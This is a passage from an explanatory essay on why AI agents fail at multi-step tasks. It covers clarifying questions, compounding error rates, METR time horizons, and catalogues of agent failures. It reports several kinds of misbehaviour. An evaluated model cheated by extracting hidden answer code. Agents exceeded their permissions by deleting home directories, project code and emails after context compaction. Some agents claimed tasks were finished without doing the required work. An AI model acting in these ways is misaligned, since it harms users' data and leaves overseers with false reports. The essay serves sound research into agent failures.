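An airline could do the same with a form for flight changes, so the agent could not rebook a customer without a date or a spending limit. But the form would catch only the gaps its designer foresaw. The customer did give a limit, so the form would look complete unless the designer had added a field for whether the limit includes baggage fees. A model could also fill a field with a guess mistaken for something the customer said. Forms therefore suit work with a short, known list of details better than open-ended requests.

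### When more questions stop helping

An agent could avoid most misreadings by asking about everything, but questions interrupt people, delay the work and eventually wear out their patience. Pu and colleagues describe an ideal agent as one that asks when the information is worth more than the interruption. As an invented example, if there is a 30 percent chance that the agent has misjudged whether the fee counts, and a wrong booking takes 40 minutes to sort out, guessing loses an average of 12 minutes, while a question takes perhaps one minute of the customer's time. Asking which of two identical aisle seats she prefers isn't worth even that minute.

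Pu and colleagues varied how much the agent thought its questions would burden the user, though they didn't quantify that burden. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was a busy executive or that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer. Over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, it asked the executive 124 questions and gained 16.7 points of partial credit from the answers. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. With the waiting user, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Going from 124 to 186 questions therefore added 6.6 points, while going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3.

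Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking about bug reports. They used GPT-5 to remove information from reports in SWE-bench Verified. A model then asked all its questions before the work started, a simulated user answered them from the complete report, and a separate agent tried to fix the bug. The fixing agent was always the same, so differences in success came from the questions. The team also trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions. The table gives results for 250 reports.

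| Questions from | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two were about equally useful, but CLARITI asked 41 percent fewer questions. As the number of questions in a set rose, success levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of them. People who report a bug can usually give their Python version or paste in an error message, but they are unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run. Even for CLARITI, the complete report contained answers to only about 37 percent of the questions, although real users may know things that they never wrote down.

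The training rewarded questions that were specific to the bug, not already answered in the report, answerable by the user, and about information linked to successful fixes. Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 percent, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its input. That may be true, but GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable than those of this weakened version, and they helped more. The content of the answers probably matters as well as their number. The experiment also leaves out questions that arise halfway through a task, such as whether a fee counts, which an agent might ask only after seeing the fare list.

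### Clearer instructions, or a better match with the checker?

If ambiguity makes agents unreliable, clearer instructions should make them succeed more consistently. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this on their OSWorld tasks by rewriting the instructions to state the criteria for success. In a separate experiment, they kept the original instructions but had a simulated user explain what was wrong after each failed attempt, with up to five retries. The table gives pass^3.

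| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Original, with feedback after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

With clarified instructions, the number of tasks completed every time rose by 48 for GPT-5 and by 22 for Claude. Kimi's gain of nine was not statistically significant. The feedback also helped more than plain retries, which had raised Kimi's pass^3 only to 49.6 percent.

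Some of the feedback resolved real ambiguities. When asked to "Make Times New Roman the default Font", GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the task required changing it for every future document. When asked to add a note to a slide, Kimi added a comment instead of the required speaker note. Both readings were reasonable, and a user could have clarified either request in a sentence.

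But GPT-5, not a user, wrote the clarified instructions. It could see the code of each task's checker and added whatever the checker looked for. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in a district of Shenzhen. Its faulty checker accepted only three, so the rewritten instruction asked for three, and agents went from failing every run to passing every run. They hadn't understood the user any better, since the user wanted five. The researchers corrected 25 rewrites by hand, 20 that had made the task impossible and five that had made it trivial, but they counted the change to three addresses as a real improvement.

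Other rewrites made the work itself easier. One original instruction was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table, using Google Scholar. The new version gave the address of his profile, listed the six columns in order and explained where to find the link to his most cited paper. Success rose from 0 to 100 percent, but the agent no longer had to search for the profile, a step where it had sometimes got stuck in earlier attempts. The gains therefore came from a mix of better understanding, easier execution and a closer match with the checker, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

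Even if the gains are taken at face value, unclear instructions explain only a minority of the failures. GPT-5 failed at least once on 54.6 percent of tasks with the original instructions and on 42.4 percent with the clarified ones, so clarification reduced the number of tasks with any failure by a little over a fifth. The reduction was about a sixth for Claude and about one in 25 for Kimi. Some ambiguity may remain in the clarified instructions, but an agent that is given the checker's criteria and still fails one run in three probably has some other problem.

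### Which gaps agents can fill

Language models understand loose requests well when some kinds of information are missing. On MCP-Atlas, agents completed 75 to 92 percent of requests that left out domain knowledge or jargon included in the original version, without asking anything. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about a dozen such requests. Agents also did fairly well when a research question left out the user's preferences. In both cases, an agent can often fill in what is missing from general knowledge or from what people usually want.

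The claim fails when the missing part depends on the user. An agent can't work out from general knowledge which output she needs, which of two sources her company trusts or which files are private. When Pu and colleagues deleted goals, constraints or the location of data from MCP-Atlas requests, agents completed only 31 to 49 percent of the requests without asking. An agent that properly understood such a request would recognise that it can't be completed as written. Most of the agents in these studies either didn't notice this often enough or noticed and guessed.

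Some failures that look like poor execution are therefore misreadings. Agents succeeded on 28 percent of tasks with ambiguous context, but the same agents succeeded on 76.5 percent when the request was complete. That gap is an upper limit on misreading, because part of it comes from facts that nobody could have inferred and from agents that asked and got no answer. The ambiguous constraints in *AM-Bench* give a clearer case. In those runs, an agent that opened data it should have left alone would look careless, but the same agents kept to the rules in 98.7 percent of runs when the request stated them in full.

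## How errors add up over many steps

Agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single action, as METR noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is partly because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If a task takes n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, it succeeds with probability pⁿ.

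| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 80% | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

The last two columns show ln s / ln p, where s is the success rate for the whole task and p is the success rate per step. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets the agent do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 percent extends the task with an even chance of success from 69 steps to 693, though the gain would look trivial on a test of single steps.

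The formula also shows why execution can fall further behind understanding as tasks get longer. An agent that understands 95 percent of requests and gets each step right 99 percent of the time will fail about 10 percent of five-step tasks, and misreadings will cause about half of those failures. On 69-step tasks, it will fail slightly more than half the time, and misreadings will cause only about a tenth of the failures. The agent is no worse at any single step, but it has many more chances to make a mistake. In real tasks, understanding and execution are harder to separate, since new questions about what the customer wants can come up partway through.

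### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never recovers from an error. None of these assumptions is quite true of real agents.

Errors may cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets each step right 98 percent of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99 percent, but it completes 62 percent of 69-step tasks, rather than the 50 percent the formula predicts. It still completes about half of 693-step tasks, whereas the formula predicts about one in a thousand. If an agent is much better at some tasks than at others, the formula underestimates how often it completes long ones.

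Accuracy may also change during a task. If the error rate starts at 1 percent and rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step, the chance of success falls to 50 percent after about 55 steps, instead of 69 at a constant rate. If the later steps are easier, it takes more than 69 steps to fall that far.

Agents can also correct many of their errors. An agent that searches only for direct flights can search for one-stop flights once it notices the omission. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.9 percent right and repairs none.

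### Execution with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can carry out a long plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The test measured only execution, because the models were given both the knowledge they needed, in the dictionary, and the plan, in the sequence of words.

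Four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and three Gemma3 models, with 4 to 27 billion, had to do a series of additions without reasoning first. All but the two smallest did the first addition almost perfectly. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having got every total right. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69. Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have averaged less than about 95.5 percent per turn, so its near-perfect first turn was a poor guide to later ones. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge and most of the smaller models did the first step just as well.

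Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. This could have happened because the text grew longer or because earlier errors led to new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

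Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to produce likely continuations, and a likely continuation of a list full of errors is another error. Making models much larger largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the number of errors in the history rose.

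Reasoning before answering stopped earlier errors from causing later ones in this test. Qwen3 models in their "thinking" mode, which developers train to reason at length before they answer, were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't have this effect. The thinking models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. This protection may not extend to agents that act on the world. A model can add up the list again from the start, but an agent that booked the wrong flight at step 10 still has the wrong reservation when it reasons again at step 50.

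Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models tested couldn't handle more than six words. The leading reasoning models of 2025 did far better. The last column of the table shows the accuracy per step that each result implies under the pⁿ formula.

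| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini's, although its implied accuracy was less than 0.2 percentage points higher. Sinha and colleagues use this kind of arithmetic to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress appear to be slowing when it is not.

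This experiment is unusually clear evidence that a model can fail at execution even when it has nothing left to work out about the request. It is weaker evidence about agents, which choose among many actions and often have several acceptable plans. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, but an agent may do this because it still lacks the same information, not because its context contains the earlier mistake.

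### From steps to working time

Steps are hard to count in real work, because one agent may write a program in a single action and another in twenty. METR instead measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. According to METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

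METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs each agent several times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. According to METR's (2026) review of its statistical assumptions, the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50 percent horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Most of the tasks are software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so time horizons measure how well agents carry out tasks much more than how well they understand loose requests.

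*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simpler explanation of METR's data, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50 percent horizon, T, then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and the chance of completing a task that would take a person time t is 2^(−t/T). An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

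Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives t = T × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32 × T, so every agent's 80 percent horizon should be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates for three models on its original set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform*, by the forum user tdo (2025), lists the figures for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, METR's estimate |
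|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The prediction is too high each time, and for Opus 4.5 it is more than three times the measured value. But Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon, on which the prediction is based, is very uncertain. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives it a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the bottom of that range, Ord's rule would predict an 80 percent horizon of 35 minutes, close to the measured 27 minutes.

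Opus 4.5's results alone therefore can't rule out a constant failure rate, but the same pattern appears across METR's results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6, which means that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 (e^0.6). At that slope, the 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, rather than the third that a constant failure rate would give.

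### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Variation between tasks is one likely reason. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of the same length had the same risk of failure, GPT-5 would have mixed results on nearly all of them over enough runs.

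An invented example shows how such variation lowers the 80 percent horizon. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 24 hours on the other half, and each kind of task follows Ord's rule exactly. Across all tasks, the agent's 50 percent horizon is about 205 minutes, so the rule predicts an 80 percent horizon of 66 minutes. The true figure is 41 minutes, about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. The hard tasks quickly pull average success below 80 percent, and the easy ones then slow the decline.

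In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant failure rate after a reanalysis of METR's data and accepted a Weibull curve instead. On this curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as a task goes on when k is below 1. Estimates of k for agents cluster around 0.6, which makes the 80 percent horizon about 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon. That gives an 80 percent horizon of 21 minutes for GPT-5, close to METR's 25, and 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, still well above METR's 27. Ord had expected a lower k for Opus 4.5, which would have explained the difference, but its estimated k was similar to other agents'. He is puzzled and suspects noisy data.

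For people, k is about 0.37. A person with the same 50 percent horizon as an agent would therefore be more likely than the agent to finish very long tasks and less likely to finish very short ones.

METR's data compare success on tasks of different lengths but don't record when in a run the decisive error happened. They therefore don't quite show what the title of Ord's essay suggests, that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. In the invented example, the agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, yet the combined results look as if it falls. METR's data therefore don't contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell within single runs.

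OpenAI's figures for its own research work also fit a slower decline. According to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, leaving 21 percent. But OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and they may hand over only the long ones that look manageable.

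Part of the discrepancy comes from METR's method rather than from the agents. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too shallow, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

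Inaccurate task lengths also distort the estimates. METR calculates that 80 percent of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise gave Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. The second is a sixth of the first, only half the fraction that Ord's original rule predicts. METR's measurement problems therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

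The choice of curve matters even more at high success rates. From Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 99 percent horizon of about four minutes. METR's curve, fitted to both of the model's horizons, implies about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, so a company that needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 learns little from a 50 percent horizon. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

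### Time horizons in 2026

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50 percent horizon METR had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's published corrections imply an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Both figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged set of about 230 tasks, and include a correction for a fitting mistake that had inflated the 50 percent horizons of recent models. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. A few tasks can also change an estimate substantially. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems.

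When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. If an agent completes most of the longest ones, METR has almost no failures to help it estimate the task length at which the agent's success rate would fall to one half. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

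Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure as well. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, which doesn't show that it could do the work without errors. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs.

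In November, METR published a new analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes tasks far longer than the earlier ones and some that are more open-ended. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The exact length is somewhat uncertain because the human times for the added tasks are estimates. METR's review in March found that one in five of its earlier estimates were off by more than a factor of four.

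The new tasks also show that work can be hard for reasons other than length. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Greater accuracy at each step would not help much if the agent can't tell a useful design from a useless one.

The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's horizons give a badly misleading picture of real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the length of task that agents could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, so lower success on real work isn't surprising. Slower growth would be a more serious problem for the forecasts. But a few months of data from one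 company can't show how much slower the growth is, and the company's staff may give agents harder work as the models improve. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled after March, from 23 to 46 percent.

### What checking can repair

An agent that catches and repairs a share c of its errors can complete tasks about 1/(1 − c) times as long. But checking can also introduce errors, such as when an agent rechecks a correct booking and changes it. The table shows the effect of repairing errors for an agent that makes an error in 1 percent of its steps.

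| Errors repaired | Correct steps spoiled by the check | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 69 |
| 50% | None | 138 |
| 90% | None | 693 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 116 |
| 90% | 1% | 63 |

The agent would do better without the check in the bottom row, even though the check catches nine errors in ten. Correct steps are so much more common than errors that even a small rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit.

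Checking an agent's work at intervals can also help. Without checks, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. If a perfect check follows every tenth step and the agent can repeat a failed block of ten once, each block succeeds about 99.1 percent of the time and the whole task about 91 percent of the time. The repeats add only about ten steps on average, whereas restarting the whole task after a failure adds a hundred.

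These gains require that the agent can undo a failed block and that its second attempt is as likely to succeed as its first. Software work often meets both conditions, since an agent can run a program's tests and restore an earlier version of a file. An airline's agent can't always get back a seat it has released. And if it searched for the wrong date because it misread the customer's message, it may make the same mistake when it tries again.

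Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to check their own work did not reliably reduce errors. They told the models to verify the running total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step improved in the early turns, but the checks produced so much text that the models ran out of room and then did much worse. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They often failed at the check, sometimes because they made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating the total.

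Removing old turns from the model's input worked better, because this also removed most of its past errors. The model didn't need those turns because the latest total contained all the information required. An agent that deletes old messages may also delete the customer's 50-dollar limit, so its harness would have to keep such conditions somewhere else.

METR scores only the final result, so an error that an agent repairs along the way doesn't count against it. The failure rates that Ord calculated are therefore rates of unrepaired errors. A longer horizon may mean that an agent makes fewer mistakes or that it fixes more of them, and we can't tell which from the horizon alone. This matters to the airline because an agent that relies on fixing its mistakes may do much worse when its changes can't be undone.

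An agent also can't repair an error it doesn't recognise. If it has misread the 50-dollar limit, it needs to check its work against something other than its own reading of the request, such as the customer's answer when it shows her the full price.

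## Where multi-step execution goes wrong

A success rate or a time horizon shows how often an agent fails, but you have to read the agent's trajectories to find out what it did wrong. Two recent papers collect large numbers of failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) gathers 290 public reports of agents mishandling files on people's computers. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) annotates 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line work.

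### Wrong calls and misread results

An agent can go wrong in its first tool call. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but didn't mark the tilde as ordinary text. An unmarked tilde in a command line stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that whole directory. It had chosen a suitable tool but given it the wrong argument. This kind of error is visible in the trajectory when the command's target differs from the one the agent intended.

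Agents also choose the wrong tool. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) reviewed GPT-4o's τ-bench conversations by hand in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*. They describe a customer who asks to return an item and receive a different one. The shop treats this as an exchange, but the agent processes a return. The error is easy to spot because the record includes the tool's name, but it isn't clear whether the agent misunderstood the customer.

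Even when a call is correct, the agent can misread the result, which shows when its next statement contradicts the tool's message. Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to set up a shared directory. It used sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that the program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then ran a command to create the directory and, only if that worked, use sudo to add a group of users. The same error appeared, which meant that the directory now existed, but the agent went elsewhere and set up the permissions in the wrong place.

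### Rules lost along the way

An agent may follow a rule for most of a session and then break it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing at first. Once a session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced the conversation with a summary, and a scripted user told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent then deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

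A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a session approaches this limit, most harnesses have a model summarise the work so far, then discard the conversation and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. Because the summary is meant to keep the task moving, it usually covers the goal, the progress and the next steps, but it can easily omit a rule about what not to do.

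In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 75 of the 100 summaries left out the user's rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those sessions (37 percent), compared with two of the 25 in which the summary kept the rule (8 percent). When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so losing the rule doesn't explain every deletion. At least one of the summaries had also changed the goal, from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

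Stronger models lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used two tasks in which an agent has to recreate a program from scratch. The request contains three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules, and about two were missing after the tenth. In real programming sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they omitted descriptions of what to build.

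Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with the largest context windows, scored about as well on the benchmark when the harness compacted every 160,000 tokens as when it waited until 380,000. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules may exist only in the conversation. A test that scores only the finished program could therefore miss that the agent had lost a rule.

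An investigator has to check what text the model had when it acted to tell whether it lost a rule or ignored it. Zhong and colleagues attribute 38 of their reports to ignored instructions and 28 to instructions lost in compaction, with some reports in both groups. Their argument that a better model alone can't solve the second problem, because it can't follow a rule it no longer has, seems too strong. The model usually writes the compaction summary itself, and Salle and colleagues found large differences between models in how many rules they dropped.

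Some agents take the right kind of action but apply it too broadly. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' reports had permission to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. Another needed to find a file in the project but searched the user's entire home directory. Comparing the locations in the agent's commands with those in the request reveals this error, even when the task succeeds.

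### Repeating, not checking and stopping too soon

In the run with the shared directory, the agent's third and fourth commands were identical and failed with the same message. The clearest case of repetition is making the same call again after an error when nothing has changed. Some repetition is less obvious. In 24 percent of the failed Terminal-Bench runs, the agent noticed a problem but spent most of the rest of the run trying to fix the wrong cause, typically for another 21 steps. In another 15 percent, it mostly kept trying the same approach.

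Error messages were about equally common in successful and failed runs. But in 92 percent of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one warning while it could still recover, compared with 37 percent of failed runs. The errors in successful runs may also have been easier to fix.

Sometimes the agent gets no warning. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its second step was a command that should have moved it into the repository. The command printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the site in the wrong folder. It found out only at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository and got a message that there wasn't one. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake. Someone reading a trajectory can spot an unverified result by finding an assumption that no observation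 supports.

Agents also stop before the work is complete. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested agents in a simulated back office for an online shop. Some tasks included images with facts that appeared nowhere else, such as a handwritten delivery date. In 17 of 33 failures on these tasks, the agent declared the task finished without opening any attachment.

### The 290 reports of mishandled files

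Zhong and colleagues collected reports published between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them from the software site GitHub. A report can have several causes, so the counts in the table overlap.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Model | 168 |
| – wrong action | 130 |
| – unfollowed instruction | 56 |
| – hidden instructions from an attacker | 21 |
| Harness | 218 |
| User's review of the agent's actions | 105 |

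The wrong actions include 76 cases of pursuing the wrong goal, 50 of widening the scope and 27 of using tools incorrectly. Some of these are failures of understanding rather than execution. An agent that deletes files instead of archiving them may have misunderstood the request, and a public complaint rarely includes enough of the trajectory to tell.

The harm was often serious. In 42 percent of the reports that involved real harm or a demonstrated attack, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40 percent involved some permanent loss.

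Reports like these show what kinds of failure happen, but not how often. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a session where nothing went wrong, and nobody knows how many of those sessions there were. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but the difference may reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness without showing that it caused any harm.

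### Root causes in annotated runs

A collection of benchmark runs can show how often each cause of failure occurs, at least for the agents and tasks it covers. Zhao and colleagues used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three harnesses. For every failed run, they identified the decisive error and classified its cause.

| Root cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
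| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Choosing a reasonable strategy but executing it badly | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading output | 4.4% |
| Ignoring contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |

Zhao and colleagues judged that in about 58 percent of the runs, the agent had or could have obtained the information it needed to avoid the error. They conclude that these agents more often misused information than lacked the ability to do the task. The cases where the agent neglected a requirement come closest to showing a gap between understanding and execution, because the request stated the requirement outright.

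Two people annotated each failed run. Their agreement on the main labels was high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). But both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more similar. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models that labelled failures agreed much less on the type of each failure, with kappas from 0.23 to 0.64.

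Mishra and colleagues sorted the causes of failure on τ-bench into four groups: the agent broke a policy rule, misinterpreted the context, or gave a wrong or incomplete response, or the simulated user departed from its scenario. In one shop task, the agent tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed after the order had lost its "delivered" status, which the policy requires for an exchange. In *FAMA*, Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used model judges to classify the failures of smaller Qwen models. Broken policy rules and misinterpreted context were common in all of the models.

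### Finding the decisive error

A failed run may contain several errors, and the first isn't always the one that caused the failure. Zhao and colleagues found that agents had made and recovered from at least one error in 71 percent of successful runs. An alternative to blaming the first error is to blame the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. These two rules can pick different steps, as in the invented trajectory below. It uses the airline customer from earlier, who has one checked bag and will pay at most 50 dollars extra to fly on Friday.

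| Step | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches her reservation | Finds her 180-dollar fare and her bag |
| 2 | Searches only for direct flights | Misses the 13:40 |
| 3 | Searches for one-stop flights | Finds the 13:40 |
| 4 | Compares prices without the bag fee | Picks the 07:10, at 15 dollars extra |
| 5 | Asks her to confirm the 07:10 at that price | She agrees |
| 6 | Books the 07:10 | She has the wrong flight |

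The agent makes its first error at step 2, but correcting it wouldn't help, because the agent found the missing flight at step 3 anyway and would still forget the fee at step 4. The step 4 error is the earliest one whose correction would prevent the failure. Correcting step 5 would also work, since the customer would see that the real difference was 65 dollars and refuse. A developer who wants to remove the cause should look at step 4, while an airline could add a last safeguard at step 5.

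The rescue rule is harder to apply if it counts any change of action, rather than only corrections of errors. For example, if the agent had looked up the baggage rules at step 1, it might have remembered the fee later, even though fetching the reservation first was reasonable.

Canale and Soulis test such claims by experiment. They restore the simulated shop to its state just before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with another, and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action and subtract its success rate from that of the replacement, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. When they repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded.

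In one 44-step run, the agent gave a customer the right refunds for late deliveries, but its email to him at step 43 left out something the task required. Thirteen models each proposed one replacement action.

| Replacement | Models | Successes with it | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
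| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
| Step 42: change a refund | 1 | 0 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |

The checker flagged only the email at step 43, and fixing that step was the most dependable repair. The earliest repair the models found was looking up the right order at step 34, which also rescued some of the runs. Canale and Soulis say that the step where a repair works may not be where the failure began.

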